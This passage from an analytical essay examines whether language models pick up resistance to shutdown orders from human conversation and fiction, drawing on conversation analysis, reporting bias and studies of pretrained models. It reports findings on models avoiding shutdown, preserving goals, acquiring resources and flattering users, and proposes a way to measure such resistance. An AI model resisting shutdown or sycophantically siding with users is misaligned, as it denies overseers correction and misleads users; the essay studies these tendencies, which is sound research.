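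The customer clearly accepts the correction by saying "threads", but a researcher who searched the transcript for "yes" or "you're right" would miss it. A model trained on such exchanges could learn to use the corrected word or figure and carry on, which is what a user wants after writing "Those are the March invoices".

A shutdown differs from an ordinary correction because it removes the chance to self-correct. An agent told only "You got the dates wrong" can fix the dates. If the message adds "so we are shutting you down", the reply that conversation would otherwise favour, "Let me fix that", becomes a counter-proposal. The 1977 findings did not cover this situation, but extending them to it suggests that an offer to repair the work could come from a cooperative habit, without any attachment to staying switched on.

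### Reactance

These patterns describe how people reply but leave out what they feel. In *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), the psychologist Jack Brehm argued that people who believe they are free to do something become motivated to restore that freedom when someone threatens it. They may do the forbidden thing, want it more than before, or turn against the person who forbade it. He predicted a stronger reaction when the freedom matters more and the threat is greater. In 2005 Dillard and Shen tested the idea with health messages about flossing and drinking, some in forceful language and some in mild, and concluded that reactance is a mixture of anger and critical thoughts about the message.

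According to the work on orders, an order leaves no conversational opening for a refusal. In reactance theory, an order is also the most direct threat to a person's freedom, so it should provoke resentment. Both accounts can be right, because people often comply with orders they resent.

Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024) show that what people do when asked can differ greatly from what they want to do. An experimenter asked students to unlock their phones and hand them over, to be taken out of the room "to check for some things". Most people say they would rather refuse this request. The experimenter told some students that they could refuse, and gave others words for refusing, such as "I'd rather not".

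| | Told they could refuse | Given words for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Handed over the phone, first study (174 people) | 80% | 70% |
| Handed over the phone, second study (323 people) | 83% | 78% |
| Felt free to say no, first study (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.71 |
| Felt free to say no, second study (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.51 | 4.83 |

Having the words to refuse made people feel somewhat freer. Neither difference in compliance was statistically significant. A pilot with 38 people had found a large difference (95% against 58%), though, so a small effect remains possible. The researchers think people find it hard to refuse mainly because they don't want to offend the person in front of them and can't think of a gracious way to decline.

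The experiment did not measure reactance, and it used a request, not an order. But it gives a reason not to infer people's behaviour from their reluctance. Schlund and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people tended to comply more when reminded that they were free to say no. Reactance theory would predict this increase, because the reminder restores the freedom that the request seemed to threaten.

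A language model could reproduce the words of people in a state of reactance without valuing any freedom itself. If a model objected more to "You must stop immediately" than to "Please stop when you can", that would fit reactance theory's account of the people who wrote its training text, but it would not show whether the model itself is motivated to protect a freedom.

### The same shutdown in different words

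An operator could use any of these acts to bring the invoice job to an end, and the expected reply would change each time.

| Act | Possible wording | Expected reply | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | "Could you stop converting the invoices?" | Acceptance | Doing it, sometimes with "sure"; a refusal normally comes with an account |
| Order | "Stop now." | Compliance | Immediate and silent, or preparations that delay it |
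| Warning | "If you carry on, the disk will fill up." | Not established; Mark agreed with Deena | Acknowledgement, perhaps a change of plan |
| Threat | "If you carry on, I will shut you down." | Not established | Compliance, defiance, making light of the punishment, or doing the minimum |
| Advice | "I would stop here and check the dates." | Acceptance | Agreement, or resistance that ranges from evasion to open disagreement |
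| Accusation | "You have been corrupting the invoices." | Denial | A prompt "I haven't", or a justification |
| Correction | "Those are the March invoices." | Repair of the error | Adopting the new word or figure, with or without comment |

If models copy these patterns, threats and accusations should produce more objections than requests and orders. The prediction is better supported for accusations, because researchers have identified denial as the preferred response to them, while the evidence on threats comes from a few dinner-table exchanges.

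These wordings differ in content as well as form. The accusation contains a factual claim that the agent may have good reason to dispute, and the threat suggests that the agent could stay on by obeying. A fair test would give the same facts in every version, including the alleged error and the coming shutdown, and change only the act that the final sentence performs, such as accusing or threatening. It would also score what the agent writes separately from whether the work stops, since Lucy said "I am" and dropped the cereal at the same time.

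## Why written text records so little plain compliance

People comply with most everyday requests, so if bare acceptance is rare in text, text must underrepresent it. People often comply without speaking, writers tend to leave out whatever went as expected, and stories depend on things going wrong. Each of these adds to reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

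### Compliance without words

When someone asks for a knife and gets it, a transcriber may have nothing to write down except the request. The person who asked usually adds nothing either. In *Universals and cultural diversity in the expression of gratitude*, Floyd, Rossi and colleagues (2018) counted 928 fulfilled requests and 129 refusals in recordings from the eight-language project on small requests. The person who asked expressed thanks or approval after only 51 of the 928 (5.5%), even counting a nod or a word such as "sweet". The rate was highest in English, at 18 of 124 (14.5%), and was zero of 96 in Cha'palaa.

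A transcript of such an exchange would contain the request, followed by whatever the speakers talked about next. A model trained on it would learn that the conversation moves on after "Pass me the knife", which is closer to a silent stop than to resistance. Wordless compliance therefore makes "all right" rarer in text without replacing it with a refusal. But because nearly all refusals involve words, it does increase their share of spoken replies.

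Novelists can narrate the action that dialogue leaves out. Writers can also report an order and its fulfilment together, as in "The guard made him empty his pockets," which records compliance but contains no reply.

### What goes as expected

Gordon and Van Durme argue in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that how often a phrase appears is a poor guide to how often the thing it describes occurs. They used counts from about a trillion words of web text, collected around 2006.

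| More frequent in text | Count | Less frequent in text | Count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 | 15 to 1 |
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 | 4 to 1 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 | 6 to 1 |
| Plane crashes | 603,933 | Motorcycle crashes | 269,158 | 2 to 1 |

In the United States in 2006, motorcyclists crashed about once every 122,000 miles, and planes about once every 80 million. Phrase counts are a rough measure, because counting "was on time" misses "arrived on time" and other wordings. But better phrases are very unlikely to make breathing as prominent in text as it is in life.

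Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the distortion. The first comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who proposed that speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more. On this view, people rarely write that they paid for a book and then owned it because readers don't need to be told. The second is that people prefer to write about what interests their readers. By the same reasoning, adding "and I shut it" to "He asked me to shut the door" gives the reader little new information.

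People may not notice a reply they expect. Wallis (2023), in *Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis*, borrows earlier conversation analysts' idea that normal replies go "seen but unnoticed". In Wallis's example of friends buying rounds of drinks in a pub, nobody remarks on the friend who buys the next round, but everyone notices if a friend doesn't and will comment on it later.

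The race figures complicate this explanation, because most races have at least as many losers as winners, yet people write about winning six times as often as losing. Reporting bias therefore favours notable events, which need not involve failure or conflict. Gordon and Van Durme also expect people to report things they care about even when the outcome is unsurprising, such as deaths in a forest fire. Threats and shutdowns matter more to those involved than a request for a knife does, so writers may be less inclined to leave out that someone complied. A historian would record a city's surrender after an ultimatum as well as another city's decision to fight.

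Text can also show that compliance is normal while reporting an exception. Gordon and Van Durme point to sentences such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", where "but" implies that dropped glasses usually break. Similarly, "I told him to stop, but he carried on" implies that people usually stop when told to, and counting it only as non-compliance would miss that. Shwartz and Choi found in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* that pretrained models partly correct for reporting bias but also overestimate very rare events.

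### What makes a story

The linguist William Labov collected spoken stories by asking people questions such as whether they had ever been in serious danger of being killed. He noted that storytellers work to show why an event was worth telling, since otherwise the listener may ask, "So what?" In a 1991 essay, the psychologist Jerome Bruner argued that a story worth telling is about a breach in the expected course of events. An employee who simply follows an instruction gives a writer little material for such a story.

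In *Morphology of the Folktale* (1928), Vladimir Propp analysed a hundred Russian fairy tales as sequences drawn from 31 kinds of event, which he called functions. Near the beginning, someone forbids the hero to do something, such as leave the house or look into a certain room. The hero then does it, and the villain enters the story. Propp treated the prohibition and its violation as a pair, and a reader who knows the genre expects the hero to disobey as soon as the order appears.

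Propp's scheme also contains a lot of obedience, so it supports the first premise less well than it seems to. In some tales an adult gives a child an order instead of a prohibition, such as to take breakfast out to the fields, and the child obeys and runs into the villain on the way. Propp gave this obedience the same place in the plot as a broken prohibition. In later functions, someone asks or commands the hero to set out and the hero agrees, or someone sets the hero a difficult task and the hero completes it. A typical hero could break one rule and then do as asked for the rest of the tale.

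The hero who breaks a prohibition also doesn't need to argue about it, because he can just open the door. The convention is therefore better evidence that stories show people disregarding orders than that they show people objecting, bargaining or giving reasons. The argument from conversation predicts the latter.

### Subtitles and ordinary talk

*Conversational Feedback in Scripted versus Spontaneous Dialogues* (Pilán, Prévot and colleagues, 2023) compares 3,475 spontaneous dialogues with 715 sets of film and television subtitles. The spontaneous dialogues are in Chinese, English, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Japanese and Norwegian, and include telephone calls, interviews and joint tasks such as describing a route on a map. The subtitles date from 1990 onwards and cover drama, comedy, crime, action and romance.

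The researchers studied feedback, the small signals that show whether a listener has heard, understood or agreed. They listed cue words for positive feedback ("okay"), neutral encouragement to go on ("mhm"), negative feedback ("no") and requests for clarification ("what?"). They then looked for these words in utterances of up to three words and at the start of longer ones.

In English, feedback cues appeared in about 40 to 50% of spontaneous utterances but only 10 to 20% of those in subtitles. Feedback in spontaneous talk was mostly positive or neutral, while in subtitles a much higher share was negative or a request for clarification. Pilán and colleagues suggest that confrontation is more useful for telling a story. The pattern held across the languages, though the cue lists are imprecise. In a check against human labels, the English lists caught 89% of the feedback, but a third of what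 they flagged was not feedback.

Negative feedback can make up a larger share of feedback in subtitles than in conversation even if film characters say "no" only as often as real speakers do. Suppose that 45% of utterances in conversation contain feedback and 5% of that feedback is negative, while in subtitles both figures are 15%. In both cases, 2.25% of all utterances contain negative feedback, and subtitles look more negative only because they have lost most of the "yeah" and "mhm". The overall feedback rates are roughly accurate and the negative shares are invented, but the example shows that scriptwriters could produce the finding by deleting agreement without adding conflict.

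To check the cue counts, Pilán and colleagues trained a classifier on labelled telephone calls and ran it on all the dialogues, using machine translation where necessary. It found backchannels, the "uh-huh" that a listener offers without taking over the conversation, in 10.8% of spontaneous English utterances and 3.7% of those in English subtitles. The difference was much smaller in some languages, and in Norwegian the subtitles had slightly more. They attribute part of this to the classifier, which often missed spellings such as "hmm" and "mh" that were uncommon in its training data.

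Subtitlers shorten what actors say, so they might have cut the missing feedback. The researchers tested this on one film, *Enola Holmes*, and one episode of the series *White Collar*. Each had only eight spoken feedback signals, and 15 of those 16 were in the subtitles. In these two cases at least, the feedback was missing from the script itself. The actors also nodded 45 times in total, showing some agreement that could not appear as dialogue.

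The researchers also had language models write dialogues. They used versions of GPT-2, a small model released in 2019, and further trained some copies on spontaneous dialogue and others on subtitles. Each model wrote 100 dialogues of about 50 turns. An early version of the paper gives these figures for English, where "agreement" also includes appreciative remarks and exclamations:

| Source of the dialogue | Agreement | Backchannels |
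|---|---|---|
| Real conversation | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| Real subtitles | 7.1% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 without further training | 5.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-2 further trained on conversation | 7.5% | 13.0% |
| GPT-2 further trained on subtitles | 4.4% | 2.8% |

Without further training, GPT-2 wrote dialogue with as few backchannels as a film script. Training it on real conversation raised the rate to 13%, so the model could produce backchannels, and the shortage came from its original training text. When the first few turns of a generated dialogue contained little feedback, the later turns tended to as well.

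In the version published in 2024, generated dialogue is again much closer to subtitles than to spontaneous talk. Like the subtitles, it contains few acknowledgments such as "mhm". A classifier that separates negative feedback, such as "no", from other feedback also showed that negative feedback was less common in the generated dialogue than in the subtitles.

Most of this feedback has nothing to do with obeying anyone. "Mhm" in the middle of an anecdote means "go on". A model can also leave it out without becoming contrary. In August 2023, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a minimal sign that a listener was following a story about a horrible dinner. It replied with "Oh no, that doesn't sound pleasant" and a question about the evening, which is longer than "mhm" but just as agreeable. Pilán and colleagues have good evidence that scripts leave out small signs of assent, but they did not measure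 how characters answer orders.

### How much selection would be enough

A rough calculation shows how strongly writers would have to favour refusals before acceptance became rare in text. The video recordings of Rossi and colleagues contain 752 compliances and 90 rejections, and about 88 of the rejections were spoken. Most compliance in most of the languages was wordless. If 30% of the compliances were spoken, which fits that finding, there were about 226 spoken acceptances, or 72% of the spoken replies.

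Now let k be the number of times likelier a writer is to record a spoken refusal than a spoken acceptance. The ratio of acceptances to refusals in text is then

(752 × 0.30) / (90 × 0.97 × k) ≈ 2.6 / k

If k is 2.6, a mild preference compared with the phrase counts above, acceptances make up half of the recorded replies, so they are not rare. For them to fall to a tenth, k would have to be about 23.

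The result depends heavily on the assumed 30%.

| Share of compliances spoken | Spoken acceptances, against 88 refusals | k for equal numbers | k for acceptances to fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | Below 1 | 8 |
| 30% | 226 | 2.6 | 23 |
| 60% | 451 | 5.2 | 46 |

The bottom row may be more accurate for polite requests in English. In the recordings that Kendrick analysed, most requests phrased as questions got a spoken response, and 41% of the yes-or-no questions got a "yeah", "okay", "no" or similar word. The top row may be more accurate for orders, since people are expected to comply with them silently. If fewer than about 12% of people who comply say anything, refusals outnumber acceptances in a plain transcript, even when the transcriber leaves nothing out. This assumes that people obey orders as often as they grant small favours, which the children at the dinner tables give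 some reason to doubt.

A k of 23 is plausible. "Was late" outnumbers "was on time" by 15 to 1 in web text, so if people are punctual twice as often as they are late, writers are about 30 times likelier to mention an instance of lateness. The twofold figure is a guess, but the comparison suggests that writers could favour refusals strongly enough to make acceptance rare in anecdotes and fiction. The calculation doesn't establish that they do. It leaves out narrated compliance, which would make acceptance more common, and it starts from friends and relatives helping each other in kitchens.

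### Text with plenty of compliance

In some records, agreement is far more common than rejection. *Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca, 1997) describes a project that labelled each utterance in 1,155 five-minute American telephone calls by what it does. Of the 197,489 utterances in the main set, 10,820 agreed with or accepted what the other person had said and 338 rejected it, a ratio of 32 to 1. Direct answers to yes-or-no questions included 2,934 plain yeses and 1,340 plain noes.

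These callers were chatting about a topic and had little reason to give each other instructions. Only 719 utterances (0.4%) told or invited the other person to do something, and the coding manual's example is "Why don't you go first", so most of the 10,820 agreements must be replies to opinions and other statements. The figures are strong evidence against the idea that recorded talk is generally disagreeable, but they do not show how people respond to an order to stop. Transcribed speech is also scarce compared with written text, as Pilán and colleagues point out, so it probably has little effect on what a model learns.

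Online arguments may overrepresent disagreement. Someone who agrees with a post can press a button or just read on, while someone who disagrees has to write a reply. A thread could therefore consist mainly of objections even if most readers were persuaded.

Other kinds of text consist largely of instructions that somebody follows. A manual describes which button to press and the light that then comes on. A system log records a command and its result. In code reviews, programmers leave comments such as "rename this variable", and the reply is often just "Done". Text from the last few years also includes many conversations in which a user asks an AI assistant for something and the assistant normally provides it. All of these resemble the situation of an agent converting invoices more closely than a fairy tale does.

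Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to differ between genres, and how well the first premise holds probably varies by genre too. It is plausible for fiction and personal anecdotes but looks wrong for manuals, logs and assistant transcripts. A single figure for all text would hide this difference and would depend mainly on how much of each genre a developer had collected.

None of the counts described here isolates replies to threats or to orders to stop, which matter most to the argument. Such orders are uncommon in the recordings of everyday requests. Of the 73 imperatives in Kendrick's English data, six began with "don't". Subtitles contain many more lines, but they usually lack speakers' names, so a researcher who finds "Put the gun down" followed by "No" cannot be sure a second person said "No". Novels would be easier to use, because the narrator normally says who is speaking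 and whether the person put the gun down.

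## Whether pretrained models reproduce these proportions

Pretrained models learn from both novels and system logs, which contain very different amounts of compliance. A model's predictions depend on the text so far, so how rare acceptance is overall matters less than how rare it is for this speaker, in this genre and after this kind of message.

### One message in three kinds of text

Suppose the order "Stop now, we are shutting you down" appears in three documents. The acceptance rates in the last column are invented.

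| Document | What comes before the order | A likely continuation | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film script | A scene heading and an engineer facing a computer | The computer objects | 10% |
| System log | Timestamps, commands and their results | A line recording that the process saved its state and exited | 95% |
| Assistant transcript | A user's requests and an assistant's answers | "I've stopped. 5,012 invoices are done." | 80% |

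If nine in ten such orders come from film scripts and the rest come equally from logs and transcripts, people and machines accept about 18% of the orders in the whole collection. A model that recognises a log should still predict acceptance 95% of the time. When the model cannot be sure of the genre g, its prediction is a weighted average:

P(accept | c) = Σ P(g | c) × P(accept | g, c)

If the model gives a 20% chance that the log is part of a film script, its predicted rate of acceptance drops to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%. Refusals in fiction can affect an agent through this kind of uncertainty. The invoice agent's context is mostly commands and output, as in a log, but the order to stop is an English sentence addressed to "you", as in dialogue.

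Small details of format can decide which kind of document a model continues, even after post-training. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a post-trained model, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation. The model continued the text as if it were part of a data file from a programming notebook instead of writing a poem.

A model that matched the rate of acceptance in each genre would therefore accept nearly all stop orders in logs, so accurate copying alone would not make agents resist. The argument holds only if text about agents contains little acceptance, or if the model applies patterns from other text when it acts as an agent.

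### Whether models correct for what people leave out

A model may also depart from the proportions in its training text in a consistent direction. Shwartz and Choi tested this in 2020 with facts that people seldom state. They took how often a person blinks, eats, dies and does other things in a lifetime, and compared these frequencies with phrase counts and with the scores that three language models gave to the same verbs. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence from the real frequencies was 2.94 for the phrase counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2. The models overestimated dying even more than the phrase counts did. The researchers also asked the largest GPT-2 model what happened after a man turned on the faucet. In one sample, water flowed into the bathtub, and in another,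 the man's blood sprayed everywhere.

Small models made the same kind of error with colours. Writers mention green bananas more often than yellow ones because readers already expect bananas to be yellow. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that models amplified this bias by about 5% on average for objects with one typical colour and 6% for objects with several.

Larger models were better at naming the typical colours of objects in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022), which tested them on sentences such as "It is known that most bananas have the color". For the 198 objects with a single typical colour, choosing the colour that most often came before the object's name in Google Books gave the right answer 43.9% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM model got 53.0% right at 8 billion parameters (the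 adjustable numbers in a model), 73.2% at 62 billion and 80.8% at 540 billion. Without the examples, the largest version got only 53.0% right. Across all 521 objects, the larger versions also agreed more closely with human judgments and slightly less closely with the book counts.

Scale helps less when the missing information is hard to piece together from other text. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) examines models that learn from images with captions. Captions seldom state how many objects there are, where they are relative to one another, what is absent, or what happened before or after. The researchers estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in one large collection convey spatial relations. More data and larger models did not bring the ability to reason about these things, but captions that people wrote to careful instructions did. Kamath and colleagues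 point out that a model can combine what it learns about "black" from shoes and from horses, because the word means much the same for both, but that this is harder with "before", because the moments before a game and before an exam look nothing alike.

Compliance is probably closer to the colour case, since manuals, logs and narration all show people or machines doing as they are told. A large model could learn from them that people usually comply, but this knowledge need not change the dialogue it writes. To continue a half-finished thriller, the model has to predict what a thriller would contain, rather than supply a fact about the world as it does when completing "Most bananas are". A good predictor would answer "yes" if asked whether people normally obey the police, and still have the suspect run. This may be why generated dialogue can resemble film subtitles even when a model's general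 knowledge is accurate.

The colour studies use only factual questions, so they don't test whether the dialogue a model writes contains more compliance than its training text.

### What pretrained models choose

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) put multiple-choice questions to models of several sizes, before and after different amounts of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is post-training that rewards replies people rate highly. According to Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more strongly favoured preserving their goals, and that more RLHF increased the preference for avoiding shutdown. The effect of size fits the idea that better predictors imitate people more closely. Because RLHF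 also changes the answers, those of a finished assistant are poor evidence of how the pretrained model would have answered.

Perez and colleagues also tested whether models agree with the user. In one question, a researcher states her view of her field and then asks for the model's view. Larger models sided with the user far more often, even without RLHF, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. Perez and colleagues suggested that pretrained models learn to do this from online discussions between like-minded people.

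*OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* reports a different result for another company's pretrained models. On the same kind of question, where 50% would mean no leaning, OpenAI's davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and its later davinci-002 53.5%. Larger models did not agree more often. An OpenAI employee added that the pretrained GPT-4 scored 56.7% on 1,000 questions. The results hardly changed when the analysis counted how often the agreeing answer was more likely instead of averaging its probability. Two OpenAI models with further training were clearly sycophantic.

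Nobody has fully explained the difference between the two companies' models. One commenter on the analysis suggested that people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others, so the result would depend on the training text and the prompt. If so, learning from human text does not by itself produce a fixed tendency to agree or object. Agreeing with Alice's opinion also differs from obeying her order to stop.

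In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and gave them 4,174 questions. Each question had two possible actions for an AI assistant, one aligned with its developers' aims and one misaligned but useful for many goals, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. They use "alignment prior" to mean the spread of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a pretrained model draws on when a prompt casts it as a particular character.

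The model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action on 45% of questions based on articles and 40% of questions based on textbooks. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the model chose the aligned action only slightly more often than chance. Removing most of the text about AI lowered the rate on article questions from 45% to 31%, which suggests that much of the misalignment came from what people write about AI. The remaining 31% could come from human habits, from AI text that the filter missed, or from a fairly small model failing to understand some questions. The totals also combine shutdown with deception, flattery and other subjects, so they don't measure how often the model would accept an order to stop.

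Davaripour tested shutdown more directly, though on a very small model that may already have been through post-training. Each of 96 scenarios offered a choice between STOP, which accepted the shutdown, and KEEP, which left the process running. Davaripour recorded which option's letter the model gave the higher probability as the next token. Each scenario was shown with the options in both orders, and the model favoured STOP in 76 of 192 cases (39.6%).

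Half the scenarios concerned the responding process and half concerned another process. Among the scenarios that an automatic detector had correctly identified as being about shutdown, Davaripour reports that the model favoured KEEP in 33 of 68 cases (49%) when its own process was to stop, and in 51 of 76 (67%) when another process was. A model that had learned to argue against its own shutdown should show the opposite pattern. But some answers changed when the options swapped places, so the test partly measured a bias towards one letter or position.

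Rewording a question helps separate a stable leaning from an effect of format. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) calls a bias deep if the same answer survives rewording, as when a model asked in different ways for a random butterfly keeps choosing the monarch, and shallow if it disappears. In Olmo-3-7B, most of the deep bias was already present after pretraining, while shallow bias grew at every later stage. If the same holds for replies to orders, a habit from pretraining should survive rewording, and an objection that appears under only one wording is more likely to come from post-training. Choosing a butterfly is very different from answering an order, so this is only a guide for designing a test.

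### Whose replies a model copies

The people in the training text respond to orders in many ways, so it matters which of them a model imitates. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a conversation with a language model as role play. The prompt describes a character, and the model responds as the training text suggests such a character would speak. At the start, the model's possible continuations may belong to different characters, and each sentence it produces narrows the range.

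"Role play with large language models" compares a model to a player in a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model that claims to have thought of one may only be giving answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object. A pretrained model told to stop might likewise accept in one sample and plead to continue in the next, without either reply being its real view.

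Most characters who say "I" in the training text are human. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that, without suitable further training, a model may well say what a human would say when threatened. Their argument is close to the argument from conversation, but it applies only to threats, so it gives no reason to expect a model to plead when a user asks, "Could you switch to the other file?"

Marks and colleagues extend this idea to finished assistants in the persona selection model. In their account, post-training refines a character they call the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that reply. As an example of human traits persisting, they describe a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, though probably no one had trained it to say so.

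Lu and colleagues (2025) found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. Helpful, professional humans are close to the Assistant's end. The models already had this direction before post-training. Other researchers found that internal features associated with chatbots such as Alexa are often active when a model answers a user.

If this account is right, the replies of helpful professionals and earlier AI systems matter most. A three-year-old's reply to a threat about pudding or a film villain's reply to the police should matter much less. A bookkeeper whose client says "Stop working on those invoices" would normally stop, perhaps after asking what to do with the half-finished ones. Persona selection therefore predicts more acceptance than the average across all text. It would not remove habits that professionals share with everyone else, such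 as giving a reason when they refuse. And a bookkeeper never hears the second half of the message to the agent, "we are shutting you down", so the model has to draw on some other kind of character or situation to respond to it.

Later models also learn from the output of earlier ones. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that developers who train a new model on an older model's answers are in effect teaching it to be the same kind of entity. The new model might then pick up the older one's way of responding to a stop order, even if the developers chose the answers for another reason, such as correctness. As this material accumulates, human conversation would become a less direct source of how models respond to such orders. Models could still pass on a tendency to object, or they could pass on a tendency to say "Understood" and stop.

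Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a preference created by post-training. In the prompt, a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model tends to favour and a harmful one it tends to avoid, and the text stops just before the result. In one version, where heads meant the favoured task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, the pretrained model behind it typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The preference appeared even though the model was completing the user's words. A tendency to avoid shutdown could arise in the same way, so finding one in an assistant would not show that it came from human text.

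Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the Assistant character explains an assistant's behaviour, and they expect longer post-training to leave more room for goals that don't belong to any character. Shanahan and colleagues confined their account mainly to pretrained models because they thought further training might weaken the distinction between the model and the role it plays.

### A direct measurement

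A researcher could test the second premise by comparing a pretrained model's replies with the replies in its own training text, in five steps.

1. Write matched messages that give the same facts but vary the act (a request, an order, a threat) and the person or system addressed (a character in a novel, an employee, a software agent).
2. Define which continuations accept and which resist, counting narrated actions and log entries as well as speech. Counter-proposals need a category of their own.
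3. For each context c, add up the probabilities the model gives to accepting continuations, P(A | c), and to resisting ones, P(R | c). The log-odds of acceptance are log[P(A | c) / P(R | c)]. They are zero when the two are equally likely and negative when resistance is likelier.
4. Find messages of the same kind in the training text and count the replies that accept, a, and those that resist, r. The corresponding figure for the text is log(a / r).
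5. Subtract the figure for the text from the figure for the model. Zero means the model reproduces the text, and a negative result means it resists more than the text does.

All the numbers in this example are invented, and the logarithms are natural ones.

| Message | Text: accept, resist | Text log-odds | Model: P(A), P(R) | Model log-odds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a character in a novel | 40, 60 | −0.41 | 0.10, 0.15 | −0.41 | 0 |
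| Threat to a character in a novel | 20, 80 | −1.39 | 0.05, 0.20 | −1.39 | 0 |
| Order to a software agent in a log | 90, 10 | 2.20 | 0.30, 0.10 | 1.10 | −1.10 |

The model's probabilities don't add up to 1 because some continuations neither accept nor resist. In the first two rows, the model resists more often than it accepts, but only as much as characters in novels do. The third row would matter most to the argument, because resistance would have spread into a setting where the text contains little of it. The model's odds of accepting there are 3 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 in the text.

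The researcher would need enough examples to trust such a difference. The standard error of the text's log-odds is roughly √(1/a + 1/r), which is 0.33 for 90 acceptances and 10 refusals, so chance in the counts would be unlikely to explain a difference of −1.10. With 9 acceptances and 1 refusal, the ratio would be the same, but the standard error would be 1.05 and chance could easily explain the difference. Threats to software agents may be too rare outside fiction to count.

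Reply length also skews the comparison, because a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. "All right" will nearly always be more probable than any particular twenty-word refusal, even if refusals as a group are more common. One solution is to have the model generate a thousand replies to each message and sort them by the same rules as the replies in the text. The shares of accepting and resisting replies then estimate P(A | c) and P(R | c) without the researcher having to guess every possible wording in advance.

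No published study appears to have made the full comparison, but some have done parts of it. Davaripour computed the difference between the scores for KEEP and STOP, but did not compare it with any text. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* measures the difference in log-probability between researcher-written answers that show a behaviour, such as resisting shutdown, and neutral answers. It uses this difference as a reward for generating training data, not to find out what a pretrained model had learned from people. Liu and colleagues compared models' probabilities with human judgments and with counts from text, but they studied colours, and their text came from Google Books, which may differ from the models' training data. Tice and colleagues have released their models and training data, so a researcher could count replies to orders in the text those models learned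 from.

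## How post-training makes models agree

Much of post-training makes a model less likely to object, which counts against the third premise, that some of a pretrained model's tendency to object survives post-training. Example dialogues, human ratings and rewarded tasks each affect how likely a model is to accept what a user tells it.

### Examples, ratings and rewarded tasks

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict an assistant's replies to users' instructions. The penalty is the same as in pretraining, but the text is much narrower. In most of it, a user asks for something and the assistant provides it. Suppose that characters in novels obey 40% of orders and the assistant in the examples carries out 98% of instructions (both figures are invented). Training on the examples moves the model's predicted probability that the assistant will comply towards 98%. Orders to stop are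 probably rare in these dialogues, so the model has to generalise to them from orders to do something.

Next, people compare pairs of replies and developers train the model towards the kind they choose. In a common version, a second model learns to give each reply a score, r. Training then raises the average score, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. If all accepting replies score r₁ and all objecting replies score r₂, the ideal result of this training is

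log-odds of acceptance after = log-odds before + (r₁ − r₂) / β

where β is the strength of the penalty. The old tendency survives as the first term on the right. Imagine a model that accepts 40% of orders and 20% of threats, and ratings that add 2 to the log-odds of acceptance. It would then accept 83% of orders and 65% of threats. Ratings could therefore make a model far more agreeable and still leave it objecting more to threats than to orders, as the third premise requires. Real training only approximates this result, and raters might reward acceptance more in one situation than in another.

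Training on rewarded tasks favours finishing them, because an agent that stops halfway usually gets no reward. Developers can offset this by including tasks in which the agent should stop.

Many researchers have blamed the ratings for sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three families of open models whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They measured how often a model abandoned a right answer when a user argued against it, how often it sided with the user's opinion (50% would be neutral), and how often it flattered or indulged someone asking for personal advice.

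| Test | Model | Pretrained | After examples | After ratings | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons right answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
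| Flatters or indulges | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

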